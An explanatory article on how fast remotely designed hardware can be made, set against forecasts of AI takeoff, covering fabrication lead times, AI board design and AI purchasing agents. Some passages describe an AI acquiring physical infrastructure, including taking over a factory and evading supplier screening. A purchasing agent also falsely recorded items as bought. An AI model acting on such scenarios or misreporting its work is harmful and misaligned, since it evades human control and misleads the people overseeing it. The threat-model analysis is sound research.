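# How fast remotely designed hardware can be manufactured today

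## The claim of rapid physical production and how manufacturing time is measured

Remotely designed hardware is any physical object that one party designs on a computer and another makes from the files. A customer can order a circuit board, a machined bracket or a strand of synthetic DNA through a website and receive it by courier without ever meeting the maker. The time this takes matters to engineers with products to launch and to forecasts of AI takeoff, the passage from AI systems of roughly human ability to systems far beyond it. Some forecasters assume that an AI with only an internet connection could soon turn its designs into machines by ordering from existing factories and laboratories.

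*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of such forecasts, repeats philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 scale, in which a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. The scale covers gains in ability, not manufacturing. An AI could gain ability inside a laboratory's computers before anyone outside noticed, but nobody ships a new machine within minutes of designing it. In a fast takeoff, the AI would therefore come first and its hardware later, and the dispute is over how much later.

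### The 1999 exchange on "hardware fab latency"

An early round of that dispute took place on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people who hoped to use technology to go beyond human limits, and lasted less than fifteen hours. On the morning of 16 June 1999, Doug Jones (1999), who signed as "Rocket Plumber" at the Rotary Rocket Company, posted a message titled *Singularity in 18 months?/ hardware fab latency* ("fab" means fabrication or a chip factory). He was writing to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had described a runaway process in which AIs do research on ever faster computers, so that each doubling of computing speed takes less time than the one before.

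Jones objected that this ignored the time it takes to make hardware. An AI might rewrite its own software, but to think much faster it would also need faster chips. Even prototype wafers, the silicon discs on which chips are made, spend several weeks in the factory, and the software that lays out a chip runs no faster for an AI's design than for a good human one. Jones concluded that computing speed would probably double no more than once a month. Drastically shortening the time wafers spend in production would require a new factory, and human builders would slow its construction too.

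A doubling every month is fast. It multiplies speed about four thousand times in a year, and Jones put it at about 18 times the pace of Moore's law, the rule of thumb that chip performance doubled every year and a half. The message claimed only that fabrication would make the process "a bit less daunting" and give people more time to prepare.

Yudkowsky (1999) replied within four hours and moved the discussion from chips to molecules. He claimed that anyone could write a DNA sequence, email it to a supplier, get the DNA by post and send it on to a protein synthesizer "in, what, about a week?", or sooner if an AI paid for overnight courier. He also mentioned a scanning tunnelling microscope, an instrument that can move single atoms, that was already connected to the internet. The week was a guess, and Yudkowsky gave no order, supplier or delivery date to support it.

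Other members of the list questioned the chemistry. Gina Miller (1999) pointed out that a customer who wants a short protein chain (a peptide) can order it directly and skip the DNA. Eugene Leitl (1999) replied that the customer would then receive a tiny amount of impure product, with yields falling as the chain grew longer, whereas DNA inserted into a living organism could keep producing the protein indefinitely. Miller agreed that length matters, saying that chemists can efficiently make chains of fewer than about 50 units, while a protein of 500 units needs a biological system and usually a lot of purification. Both doubted what the customer would receive and in what condition, but not that a stranger could place such an order.

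That evening Jones replied that nobody was close to building a processor out of protein, and that without "a quick-turn hardware capability" the original objection held. In a second message, sent in the small hours, Yudkowsky explained that he had not meant protein processors. He asked what a traveller from eight million years in the future, carrying a backpack full of readable DVDs, could build in 1999, and how soon. He guessed that the first mail-order protein might be an assembler, a molecular machine able to build better molecular machines, so that "our current hardware plus the right information equals fast infrastructure". He admitted in the same message that he was not a specialist in nanotechnology and did not know how plausible this was.

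So Jones and Yudkowsky were mostly discussing different things. Jones was asking how fast existing factories could make the next version of an existing product, while Yudkowsky was proposing a product that would make those factories unnecessary. Jones had also criticized the doubling story, which Yudkowsky no longer defended as a forecast. In September 1998, Yudkowsky (1998) had called it an illustration of positive feedback and had listed nanotechnology among the things it ignored. In a chapter for the Oxford University Press volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) again imagined a turnaround of about a week, counted from the day an AI could first solve the protein folding problem.

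Emlyn O'Regan (1999), writing from Australia, took a third position and proposed giving the AI an unlimited budget and an account with a company that builds custom hardware. The AI would redesign its own computer, pay for the new one, transfer itself to it and repeat the process. If the supplier proved too slow, the AI could take over a factory, staffed by people if necessary, and redesign that. O'Regan conceded that this would be slower than rewriting software.

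### Three versions of the claim

The messages contain at least three claims, and evidence for one of them is often poor evidence for the others.

The modest version of the claim, O'Regan's first step, is that an AI could get one working device made. This requires complete design files, a manufacturer willing to accept them, parts that are in stock, and a person or robot to unpack and install the device. To matter in a fast takeoff, each attempt would have to take days or at most a few weeks. Needing only one device, or a handful, helps a great deal.

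Yudkowsky's version depends less on factories and far more on the design. A few laboratory orders, each taking about a week, would give the AI a physical capability that nobody had before, such as molecular machines that build other machines. The product would have to work after very few trials. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a current statement of this view. It accepts that an AI would have to spend some time on physical tests but argues that the delay would probably not hinder a superintelligence much. It also offers algae, which run on sunlight and can double their numbers in under a day, as proof that self-copying micro-factories are possible. Algae are fair evidence of that, but they don't show how long the first artificial micro-factory would take to make, which the supplement treats as a separate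 question.

The largest version of the claim is the industrial explosion, in which physical output grows very fast once machines can make more machines without human labour. It requires robots that can do the work of factories, mines and power stations, including making more robots. Its timetable is looser, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that output at the peak could double every few years or even months. A company's ability to deliver five circuit boards within days is nearly irrelevant to this version, though it would be useful to an AI that wants to build a single device.

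In all three cases, a fixed delay matters more as everything around it speeds up. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), if the returns to AI research stayed at recently estimated levels and no other bottleneck appeared, fully automating that research would speed up AI progress tenfold within about a year and a half. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks, so a chip that took ten weeks to arrive would be two years out of date by today's measure. The same paper reports a lack of direct evidence on how much time-intensive processes could slow progress. Manufacturing is one such process, and people have long measured how much time it takes.

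### Lead time, cycle time and process time

Those timings are easy to misread because people measure them between different points. Lead time runs from placing an order to receiving the goods, including any wait in a queue. Cycle time is the time an item spends inside the production process. The US government's page on *Manufacturing Cycle Time* defines it as running from the order's arrival on the plant floor to the end of manufacturing, assembly and testing, which excludes earlier paperwork and later shipping. Process time is the part of cycle time when something is actually happening to the item.

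Stock can make lead time the shortest of the three. Semiconductor products take from 12 weeks to more than six months to manufacture, according to *Understanding Lead Times*, a guide by the components trade association ECIA, but most orders arrive sooner. A distributor may have finished parts on the shelf, or the manufacturer may hold completed wafers that need only cutting, packaging and testing, or wafers partway through the factory. A buyer who wants one device therefore benefits from months of work done before the order. Large orders soon exhaust this stock and often have to wait for the full cycle, as do orders for unpopular parts.

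Rajan Suri, an industrial engineer at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, devised "manufacturing critical-path time", a measure of production time that holding stock does not shorten. It is the typical calendar time from a customer's order, along the critical path, to delivery of the first usable item (Heston 2014, *Uncovering waste with an all-encompassing metric*). The critical path is the longest chain of steps in which each must wait for the one before. The time for anything the factory bought or built ahead of the order counts in full. UW–Madison's *Why Focusing on Lead Time, Not Just Efficiency and Cost* describes the measure as the time to fulfil an order when starting from scratch.

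By that measure, Heston reports, work on the item often makes up less than 1% of the total time. Suri draws each job as a bar, with grey for time when someone is working on it and white for time when nothing is happening. The typical bar is mostly white, with thin strips of grey.

Reducing this waiting is probably the most promising way to speed up production, but it requires spare capacity. According to UW–Madison's article, jobs wait because factories keep their equipment as busy as possible, which builds up long queues. The simplest textbook model has a single machine, with jobs that arrive at random and take random times. In this model, the average time a job spends at the machine, including waiting, equals the average process time divided by the fraction of the day for which the machine stands idle. That is twice the process time when the machine is busy half the time, ten times at 90%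 busy, and twenty times at 95%. An article on EmbeddedRelated, a website for electronics engineers, explains that wafers in chip factories also spend most of their time waiting, and that a factory could shorten its cycle time by lowering its production rate. Finishing each item sooner therefore means making fewer items, unless the factory installs more machines.

### Little's law

A simple theorem ties these quantities together. Little's law, which the operations researcher John Little proved in 1961, can be written for a factory as:

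**average time in the system = average work in progress ÷ throughput**

*Little's Law* (Little and Graves, 2008) gives the example of a chip factory that starts 1,000 wafers a day and has an average of 45,000 wafers in the factory. Dividing the second number by the first gives the average time a wafer spends there, 45 days, without tracking individual wafers.

The proof starts with the total number of days that all items spent in the factory over some period. Dividing that total by the length of the period gives the average number of items present, and dividing it by the number of items gives the average stay. Both averages come from the same total because, as Little (2011) puts it in *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary*, an item in a queue is also waiting. The law holds regardless of how many machines there are or in what order they take the jobs. It does need either a reasonably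 steady flow or careful counting at the start and end of the period, and Little warns that it is exact only as a measurement of what has already happened. To forecast next month's wait, a manager still has to forecast the other two quantities in the law.

In October 2015, PCB007 Magazine interviewed the engineer behind a new automated circuit-board line at the American manufacturer Whelen Engineering. The line finished a panel every 75 seconds, or 48 an hour, and each panel took four and a half hours to go from deburring (smoothing the drilled holes) to final finish. By Little's law, about 216 panels were on the line at any moment. One of the interviewers compared the four and a half hours with about four weeks at a conventional plant, including its queues. With the 50-hour working week Whelen was planning and the same hourly output, a four-week cycle would mean about 9,600 panels in the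 building, and nearly all of the additional panels would be waiting their turn.

The interview also shows how easily different measures of manufacturing time can be confused. Before it built the line, Whelen waited six weeks on average for a board. The six weeks were the time to get a board, whereas the four and a half hours cover only one stretch of its production.

Little's law also limits what customers can gain by paying for priority. If throughput and work in progress stay the same, so does the average wait, and an order that jumps the queue gains time that other orders lose. Paying for priority can therefore speed up one device but not every order at once, which is what an AI trying to expand a whole industry would need.

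### Adding up a schedule

Most hardware does not work the first time, so a project goes through several rounds of making, testing and correcting. The total time T is the sum, over all the rounds, of seven terms:

**T = Σ (D + O + P + F + A + S + V)**

Here D is design, O is ordering (including the manufacturer's checks on the files), P is the longest lead time among the bought parts, F is fabrication of the custom parts, A is assembly, S is shipping and V is testing (verification). P includes only the slowest bought part because the buyer can order all of them on the same day. The formula assumes that each stage starts only when the previous one ends. Where two stages overlap, as when a factory makes the bare board while the components are in transit, the longer of the two replaces their sum.

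Suppose that design takes 2 days, ordering 1, waiting for the slowest part 10, fabrication 5, assembly 3, transport 3 and testing 4. One round takes 28 days and three rounds take 84. If an AI did the design work instantly, three rounds would still take 78 days. If the AI instead got the design right at the first attempt, it would need one round where a human team needed three, and the total would fall to 28 days. In this example, avoiding repeat rounds saves far more time than designing faster, which is why Yudkowsky's version of the claim depends so heavily on the argument that a superintelligence would need few experiments.

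A single scarce component can outweigh all of this. If one part in the same example has a 26-week lead time, the first round takes 200 days, however fast the board maker is. It is sensible either to buy spares with the first order, so that later rounds take 18 days each, or to change the design so that it doesn't need the part.

### Hard and soft bottlenecks

Whether a delay like that one matters depends on what can remove it and how soon. A soft bottleneck is a delay that money, priority, planning or better design can remove within the period under consideration. A hard bottleneck is one that none of these can remove in that time. Comparing the period with the estimated time for the quickest remedy shows which kind a delay is. Over three months, the 26-week part is a soft bottleneck if an engineer can switch to a part in stock within a week. It is a hard one if no other part will work and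 nobody will sell from their own reserves.

Whether a shortage of factory capacity is hard or soft depends on the period considered. When demand for chips exceeds supply, manufacturers ration their output among customers, a practice called allocation. ECIA warns that lead times can take years to recover if manufacturers need new equipment and new clean rooms. The shortage is therefore hard over three months, but it may be soft over five years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts the lead time for power plants and high-tech factories at one to three years, excluding permits, and Tesla's car factory in Shanghai took ten months to build. The five-year case remains uncertain because chip factories differ from car factories, and the machines for a new plant can have waiting lists of their own.

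The label also depends on the buyer. A hobbyist may find twenty chips on a distributor's shelf in the same month that a carmaker cannot get a million at any price. Manufacturers in allocation choose among customers partly on contracts and strategy, so a new customer with plenty of money may still not get priority if it has no contract and little strategic value.

### What a published lead time is worth

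Lead-time figures come in several kinds, and the weakest is the sales promise. *PCB Manufacturers Offering the Shortest Turnaround Times*, a guide from the circuit-design software company Altium, says one manufacturer can complete and ship some boards in "as little as 24 hours". That figure is a minimum and excludes delivery, which the guide notes can add several days for overseas orders. Such a promise is decent evidence that a 24-hour turnaround is possible, but poor evidence of how long a given customer will wait.

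A quote is better, because the manufacturer has set a date for a particular job, but the date can still slip if raw material arrives late. I-Connect007 (2015), a trade publisher, described the quick-turn board maker APCT as unique in confirming when its material would arrive before quoting a time. Some competitors addressed the same risk by keeping a supplier's material on their own premises. A company that does neither is guessing that its supplier will have the material in time.

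The best evidence is a measured delivery, with the dates of order and arrival. The measured time can differ greatly from the published figure in the conditions that matter most. ECIA recalls that during the pandemic the dates in order confirmations differed from published lead times, sometimes dramatically, and even a confirmation is only a forecast. However, people tend to publish the measurements they are proud of, and Whelen's figure of four and a half hours came from the engineer who built the line.

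These figures also depend on when the count starts. A job shop can count from the moment it releases a job to the floor, but Heston notes that for some jobs this leaves out all the office work that comes first: engineering, purchasing, programming, scheduling and correspondence with the customer. For a design that no factory has made before, that work can take longer than the cutting.

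## From a design file to an accepted order

Before manufacturing starts, the customer has to decide what the device must do, turn that into exact design files and get a manufacturer to accept them. The customer can do all of this remotely, so an AI with only an internet connection might save more time here than at any later stage.

### The steps and their usual times

A circuit board design begins with a specification of what the device does, how big it may be and what it may cost. An engineer turns this into a schematic, a diagram of which components connect to each other. The next step is layout, which means placing the components on the board and routing the copper tracks that join them. For a machined part, a 3D model and a drawing with tolerances replace the schematic and layout. The design software then exports the manufacturing files, which for a board include an image of each copper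 layer, a drilling file and the bill of materials, the full list of parts.

Layout has usually been the slow step. VentureBeat puts it at four to eight weeks for a moderately complex board and three months or more for a computer or car electronics. Exporting the files takes minutes, and many board makers' websites price a standard design almost as fast.

Ordering depends on office hours. A web quote from Sierra Circuits (2020), a Californian board maker, gave the customer 3 hours and 36 minutes to order 44 assembled boards for shipment by 7 August. The cut-off was 5 p.m. Pacific time on business days, so missing it on a Friday would probably delay the order until Monday. Sierra's engineers would check the files for free before production. If they found a problem, the customer had to resolve it quickly or risk a later shipping date.

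Paying more can shorten delivery. Vector Fabrication quoted SLAC, a US national laboratory, $575 per assembled board for delivery in four weeks or $845 for delivery in two, with a minimum order of 25. For 25 boards, the faster option would have cost $6,750 more, an increase of 47%. The price included all components except three that were not in stock, one of them SLAC's own custom chip, so neither delivery time covered the wait for those parts.

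### How much of the design AI can do

AI's share of the design work has grown quickly during 2026. In March, *HWE-Bench* (Qiu, Xiao and Pan, 2026) tested leading language models on 300 board designs from open-source projects. Each model received a description of the circuit and its components' datasheets, and had to produce a complete schematic. The researchers checked the connections against electrical rules and simulated the circuit to see whether voltages and currents stayed within safe limits. The best model had an overall pass rate of 8.15%.

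By November that figure was out of date. Anthropic's *Claude can design electronic prototypes from start to finish* (2026) describes three devices that the company's model Claude designed: a handheld virtual pet, a speakerphone and a hub for a voice assistant. The prototypes worked without anyone having to correct the circuits. About a year earlier, the models Anthropic tried could not reliably lay out a board. Three devices are a much smaller sample than 300 tasks, but they were physically built and switched on.

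OpenAI said in the same year that its model GPT-6 Astra could turn a finished schematic into a fully routed board in KiCad, a free design program. In *Can AI Now Design PCBs That Just Work?*, Posch (2026) wondered whether this worked only under controlled conditions, as with most automatic routers.

*PCBRouteAgent* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the success of automated routing depends on the board. The system first uses simple rules to plan the order of the connections, the region each should cross and where each should change layers. KiCad's routing engine then draws the tracks. When a connection keeps failing, a language model receives a report of the failure and revises that part of the plan, keeping the tracks that already work. The system routed all 128 synthetic boards cleanly. On three sets of real boards, its success rates were 94.9%, 100% and 40%.

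Even on the third set, the system completed about 95% of the connections on average and left 6.3 rule violations per board, compared with 32 for the best earlier tool. Engineers could probably repair many of those boards faster than they could route them from scratch. But Zhang and colleagues also found faults on fully connected boards, where the system had not accounted for differential pairs, two tracks that carry one signal and have to be routed together.

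AI also designs radio chips. *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones* (Toohey, 2026) describes work at Princeton in which an AI designs the chips without human templates, and its designs outperform human ones.

People remain more involved in the specification. *Surveying GenAI-based Automation in Printed Circuit Board Design and Test* (2026) found that this stage still needed a person to step in or check the result, and that only one of the works it covered used a language model to compare the generated design with the specification. This comparison matters because a board can obey every electrical rule and still do the wrong thing. An AI building a device for its own purposes would write the specification itself and would not have to wait for approval, but it would lose a chance to catch its mistakes.

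### Project Speedrun

The most fully documented case of automated layout is Project Speedrun, which the Los Angeles company Quilter announced in December 2025. Quilter's software, which is not a language model, learns to place parts and draw tracks by trial and error. It scores points when the layout meets electrical, thermal and manufacturing limits.

The project produced a small Linux computer made of two boards. A dense module holds the processor and memory and plugs into a larger baseboard that carries the connectors. Together they have 843 components with 5,141 pins. According to Quilter's *Project Speedrun*, professional designers quoted 428 hours to lay out both boards by hand (238 for the baseboard and 190 for the module). The software completed the layout in 27 hours, and an engineer then spent 38.5 hours cleaning it up (12 on the baseboard and 26.5 on the module). Both boards worked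 when the engineers first switched them on, and the computer booted Linux without rework.

On these figures, the software cut human layout work by a factor of eleven, although the 428 hours were estimated rather than worked. Quilter's *Cleaning Up an AI-Designed Computer* (2025) describes how engineers spent the remaining hours. They widened the copper areas that carry power, and they readjusted the lengths of many tracks because the software had not accounted for the delay signals pick up when passing between layers.

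Quilter says the design took less than a week, but press accounts disagree about what that week included. VentureBeat says it covered everything from schematic to fabricated boards. Nijhawan (2026), in *For the First Time, AI Designs a Computer*, says it ended with a layout ready for fabrication, which must be right, because manufacturing alone took about another week. Sierra Circuits made the bare baseboard in three days and assembled it in three more. The module needed a finer process and "ran a bit longer" (Quilter, 2025). If Sierra counted working days, layout and manufacturing took at least eleven working days, or a little over two weeks. That excludes shipping and any time the factory spent waiting for answers to its questions.

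A good deal of work also came before the week began. The circuit was a reference design published by the chip company NXP, and Quilter kept the schematic identical so that any failure would point to the layout. Quilter's *Preparing an AI-Designed Computer* (2025) describes how engineers converted the files from one design program to another, labelled the sensitive connections, fixed the positions of the connectors and decided where each group of components would go.

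The module needed more help. Quilter's *Compiling an AI-Designed Computer* (2025) reports that the engineers kept the component positions from the human design and hand-drew some of the tightest tracks around the large chips. They ran the software every night and improved it between runs. Early attempts completed only 60–70% of the connections and failed on most differential pairs. The successful run completed 98.7% of the connections in 15 hours. The week therefore excludes the time spent improving the software until it could do the job.

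Quilter had also built both boards beforehand from NXP's human-made layout. Those builds confirmed that the circuit and the purchased parts worked, and the engineers learned from them how to install the operating system. The successful first boot is therefore strong evidence that the new layout works, but it is weak evidence that an AI could get a new circuit right the first time. Anthropic's three devices are better evidence of that because Claude designed their circuits too.

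The boards booted, and Quilter's *Validating an AI-Designed Computer* (2025) reports that the computer ran a camera, a display and a fast network connection at the same time without crashing. Tests of radio interference, heat and long-term reliability were still to come. According to VentureBeat, Quilter's software was limited to about 10,000 pins and signals of about 10 gigahertz at the time of the announcement, while the most complex boards can have more than 100,000 connections.

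### Fifty-eight questions from the factory

Quilter's first account of the project skipped the stage between finished layout and production. Quilter's *Manufacturing an AI-Designed Motherboard* (2026) described that stage eight months later. Sierra's engineers had raised 58 points about the files, 37 on the baseboard and 21 on the module. Not all were faults, but each needed an answer.

Only 10 points were about whether the physical layout could be manufactured, and most of those came from a misunderstanding. Quilter had a quote for a process that can make tracks two thousandths of an inch wide, but Sierra's reviewers checked the files against the rules for the company's standard process and asked for wider tracks. Another 18 points were gaps or contradictions in the documents, some of which Quilter had inherited from NXP. Seventeen concerned assembly, such as unclear markings for part orientation,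 and 13 concerned the supply of parts.

Several of the problems could have ruined boards. The digital outline for a replacement USB connector, which came from a parts library, wrongly showed an insulating coating over holes that needed solder. *Case Study* (Mitra, 2026), Sierra's own account, also mentions a stray piece of copper left over from converting the design between programs. Domestic suppliers did not have the laminate that NXP specified, the sheet material from which boards are made, so Sierra proposed another. Sierra's engineers made many of the corrections, and Quilter reviewed and approved them.

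Neither company says how many days this exchange took. An AI customer could answer each question within seconds, at any hour, but it would still have to wait for the factory's engineers to read the files and reply. Automatic checks could remove many of the document errors before the order, but the missing laminate would still be out of stock. Quilter advises agreeing on the process and its rules with the factory's engineers before ordering, which moves some of the waiting earlier and should reduce the total.

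Quilter adds that most of the knowledge that settled these points "isn't written down anywhere", because designers learn it over years of seeing which boards fail. That puts an AI trained mainly on text at a disadvantage, but this might not last, since an AI placing hundreds of orders could collect more replies from factories in a month than most designers see in years.

Sierra built ten pairs of boards, and every pair worked. Quilter paid standard commercial rates and used the ordering process open to any customer.

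### AI agents as buyers

Engineers at Quilter placed the Speedrun order. The longest public record of AI systems doing their own purchasing comes from shops. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a version of Claude ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office, and later others in New York and London. The first version lost money and promised over-optimistic delivery times. For the second phase, Anthropic gave the agent newer models and better tools, and told it to research prices and delivery times before answering a customer. It then quoted higher prices and longer waits, which were more realistic.

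By the end of 2025 the agent could reliably find suppliers and set profitable prices. It could not pay because Anthropic had withheld access to a payment interface so that the agent would always check with a person before buying. A second agent handled custom goods. It put images on shirts, hats and stress balls and ordered them. These were small manufacturing orders, though a printed shirt raises far fewer questions for the manufacturer than a circuit board does. People still delivered the goods and stacked the shelves, and they had to stop the agent from signing an onion contract that US law forbids.

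Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the project, has since given agents more freedom. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson as doubting that people could run the vending machine much better. Larger tasks went less smoothly. About 25 journalists asked an agent called Vendo to buy supplies for a conference. When it received dozens of requests at once, it lost track of several orders and recorded items as bought when they were not. It then ordered everything the night before the event, and the goods arrived just in time.

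At Andon's shop in San Francisco, an agent with a budget of $100,000 and a three-year lease hired staff but placed large unnecessary orders, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that another agent, which ran a café in Stockholm, negotiated with suppliers, hired two baristas and took in more than $4,000 in two weeks. The agent also missed its main wholesaler's order deadline five times and had to buy emergency supplies by courier. It placed ten orders with one supplier in 48 hours, wasting $106 in delivery fees, and bought 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove.

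Some of these mistakes would harm a hardware project more than others. Duplicate orders waste a little money but no time. A missed deadline delays the project by a day or so, but a wrong part can waste a whole round of building and testing. In Lichtenberg's article, Petersson says that the agent does well with a single task and struggles with a hundred in parallel. Ordering from a bill of materials with hundreds of lines seems closer to the second case, unless a board maker buys the components itself, which reduces the work to one order. Newer models will probably make fewer of these errors, and ordinary purchasing software already prevents some of them.

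### People as hands

After a board is delivered, someone must unpack it, connect it, install its software and notice if it gets hot. An agent without a robot can pay a person to do this, and RentAHuman, a marketplace for such jobs, has existed since February 2026. Within weeks it had more than 11,000 job advertisements, according to Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks*. One agent helping to run a convention noticed that beer was running low and paid someone to deliver more.

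The site was unreliable in its early days. *Rent-a-Human* (Landes) reports that it claimed more than 70,000 registered workers, while researchers could find only 83 visible profiles. A $40 job collecting a parcel from a post office attracted 30 applicants, but nobody completed it. An AI waiting for a circuit board would need a similar errand done. An Ars Technica reporter earned nothing in two days on the site (*I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman*, 2026). The company has since described more ambitious uses on its Y Combinator profile, including a laundromat managed by an AI, but it doesn't say how often workers finish their tasks.

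Conventional hiring has worked better. The agent at Andon's San Francisco shop recruited two full-time workers, and the one in Stockholm posted vacancies on ordinary job sites within days of receiving the lease. Andon Labs was the legal employer in both cases. For a hardware project, a technician on a normal contract would be more useful than a stranger paid by the errand, because testing a prototype requires skill and usually more than one visit.

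### Identity, payment and export checks

Before production starts, the supplier also has to accept the customer. It normally asks for a name, an address and a payment method, and may ask a business for registration or tax details. A card payment usually clears within minutes and a bank transfer within a few days. Credit takes longer to arrange for a new company, because the supplier first wants evidence that the company pays its bills.

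Export rules depend on the product, the customer and the destination. Suppliers compare customers' names with sanctions lists and may ask what a product is for. Design files can also be export-controlled, particularly for military equipment, so a board maker may ask whether they are controlled before its engineers open them. For an ordinary commercial board and an established customer, these checks probably add minutes. They may delay a new customer's order by several days, and an order that needs an export licence can wait weeks or months.

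All of Andon's agents worked under a company's legal identity. Andon Labs signed the café lease and employed the staff. An AI that works openly for a company can use that company's accounts and payment history, which removes most of the delay. The experiments do not show how an AI would do without a company's backing.

Some people who write about AI risk argue that a customer's backing hardly matters, because suppliers ask few questions of anyone who pays. They think the division of labour encourages this, because a board maker needs files and test instructions, an assembler needs parts and drawings, and neither needs to know what the finished machine will do. They also think generous payment in advance would remove any remaining curiosity.

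Project Speedrun supports part of this argument. Sierra's 58 points were about tracks, documents, parts and assembly, and Quilter reports none about what the computer was for. But those points came from engineers whose job was to check whether they could build the boards, not from sales or compliance staff. Sierra also knew its customer, and the computer was a harmless copy of a published design, so the case is weak evidence of how a supplier would treat an unknown buyer or a suspicious product. Suppliers in some industries do ask about purpose, and many synthetic DNA suppliers screen both the sequence and the customer.

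Suppliers also need to know more about the product itself than the argument implies. Even if the customer had paid in advance, Sierra would still have needed to know which way round to mount a component and which laminate to use instead of the missing one. When a legitimate customer orders a complex board, technical questions like these are likely to take more time than any question about identity or purpose.

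## Making and assembling circuit boards

Once a factory has accepted the files, it can make a simple circuit board in about a day. In late 2026, buyers of the most complex boards wait months, and a few suppliers are quoting dates two years away. Complex boards are made with much the same machines and chemicals as simple ones, but they take longer because they have to pass through them more times and wait longer for materials and for their turn.

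### From laminate to bare board

A four-layer board has copper on both outer faces and on two layers inside, and making one involves nearly all the usual steps. The factory starts with a thin sheet of laminate with copper on both sides and coats it with a light-sensitive film. Ultraviolet light hardens the film wherever the design needs copper, and a wash removes the rest of the film. Many factories expose the film with a laser, working directly from the customer's file, so a new design needs no photographic mask. A chemical then etches away the unprotected copper, leaving the tracks. The factory uses a camera to check the sheet against the file, because nobody can repair these tracks once they are inside the board.

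The factory places the etched sheet between layers of prepreg, which is glass fabric containing half-cured resin, and adds copper foil on the outside. A press squeezes and heats the stack, usually for a couple of hours, until the resin flows and sets. The stack must then cool in a controlled way, or it may warp.

Machines drill the holes that will connect the layers. The hole walls are mostly glass and resin, which don't conduct, so a chemical bath first coats them with a very thin film of copper, and electroplating then thickens it. The Chinese manufacturer PCBWay plates every order for 70 minutes. The outer faces then go through imaging and etching, as the inner ones did.

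The factory next applies solder mask, the insulating coating that makes most boards green, and hardens it in an oven. A finish of solder, tin or gold stops the remaining bare copper from tarnishing. Finally, a machine with moving probes touches pairs of points on each board to find breaks and short circuits. For large batches, the factory may instead build a fixture that touches all the points at once, which takes extra work to set up but tests each board faster.

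### Layers and pressing cycles

A sheet of laminate has two copper faces, so layers usually come in pairs. Adding a pair lengthens production because there are more sheets to inspect and align, and the thicker stack takes longer to drill and plate. It doesn't double the time, because the factory can image and etch several inner sheets side by side and press them all together.

ALLPCB's *Quick Turn and Fast PCB prototype for Engineers and Makers* lists a production time of three days for a two-layer prototype, with each further pair of layers adding one day, up to seven days for ten layers. In small production runs, each further pair adds two days. Because the increments are so regular, the times probably come from the manufacturer's rule for quoting rather than from measurements of how long boards spend in the factory.

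Extra pressing cycles lengthen production more than extra layers do. In dense boards, some holes connect only neighbouring layers, and the factory has to drill and plate them before it covers them with the next layer. Each cycle therefore repeats pressing, drilling, plating, imaging and etching, one after another. If a cycle takes a day, three extra cycles add three days, however many presses the factory owns.

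### How a board can take one day

A two-layer board has no inner layers, so the factory can skip pressing and needs to image and etch only once. Whelen's automated line took four and a half hours from deburring to final finish, which suggests that a factory can make a simple board in a day with little waiting. Altium puts standard fabrication at two to eight weeks, so most of a normal lead time is probably waiting.

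Quick-turn factories avoid queues by running separate production lines and keeping material in stock, according to *The Guide to Quick Turn PCBs* by JLCPCB, a large Chinese manufacturer. A two-layer prototype therefore doesn't have to wait while the drills finish a batch of 10,000 panels. This speed depends on orders being small. PCBWay offers 24-hour production for up to 50 boards with a total area below one square metre, but needs five to six days for more than ten square metres.

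PCBWay's *When will express order be produced?* explains that the 24 hours for an express order run from the start of production to its end, not from payment, and that most complaints about late express orders came from misunderstanding this. JLCPCB's guide warns that one question about the design can add 24 to 48 hours before fabrication begins.

Complex boards take longer, even at quick-turn factories. JLCPCB (2026) gave a production time of five days for boards with 6 to 32 layers in a notice of 26 August 2026, although its website showed customers eight to nine days. In *PCB Fabrication Services and Production Time*, from April 2025, JLCPCB promised 24 hours for most orders, at a time when it was processing more than 20,000 orders a day. The table gives production times only.

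| Manufacturer | Board | Production time |
|---|---|---|
| JLCPCB | Most orders | 24 hours |
| JLCPCB | 6–32 layers | 5 days |
| PCBWay | Standard, under 1 m² | 24 hours |
| PCBWay | "Advanced" two-layer, under 1 m² | 5 days, or 48 hours at the urgent rate |
| ALLPCB | Two-layer prototype | 3 days, or 24 hours expedited |
| ALLPCB | Ten-layer prototype | 7 days |

ALLPCB allows a further two days for courier delivery to the United States and three to the European Union. An American customer would therefore receive a two-layer prototype about five days after production starts. With the expedited service, it would take about three days, two of them for delivery.

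Using a local manufacturer can shorten shipping time. In *Quick Turn PCB Fabrication & Rapid Prototype Manufacturing*, AdvancedPCB offers same-day, 24-hour and five-day production in the United States and says that some boards can arrive the day after the order. Its factories run around the clock, but its sales offices close at weekends. The page's 2026 holiday calendar lists Thanksgiving as 24 November, two days early, so some of the page may predate the shortage.

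### Assembly

To attach components to the bare board, a machine or a worker lays a stencil, a thin metal sheet with openings, over it and spreads solder paste through the openings onto the pads. A placement machine then picks components from reels and sets them in the paste. The board passes through a reflow oven, which melts the solder and lets it set again within minutes. Cameras inspect the board, and X-rays can show joints hidden under large chips. A board with components on both sides usually goes through the process twice. Large connectors may need a separate soldering step.

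None of this takes long for a small batch. A machine that places 5,000 components an hour would need about ten minutes to place the 843 in Quilter's computer. Preparation takes longer, because someone has to cut the stencil, program the machine and load a reel for each type of component.

JLCPCB does this preparation while the bare boards are still in production. According to JLCPCB's *SMT Service Lead Time Overview* (SMT, or surface-mount technology, means soldering components directly to the board's surface), more than 90% of assembly orders are complete within 24 to 48 hours after fabrication ends, but the guide's example of a standard order has an assembly time of five to six days. Customers can pay $47.83 for each day saved.

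With one day for fabrication, one or two for assembly and two or three for a courier, an assembled board could arrive four to six days after production starts. If the manufacturer has to create a new entry in its component library, that can take another 48 hours. These times also exclude any time the factory spends waiting for the customer's reply. Some components have to spend 48 hours in a drying oven before soldering, because moisture inside them could turn to steam and crack them.

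Those are advertised times. The six days Sierra Circuits spent on Quilter's baseboard are a better guide to how long a complex board takes, because those boards were delivered.

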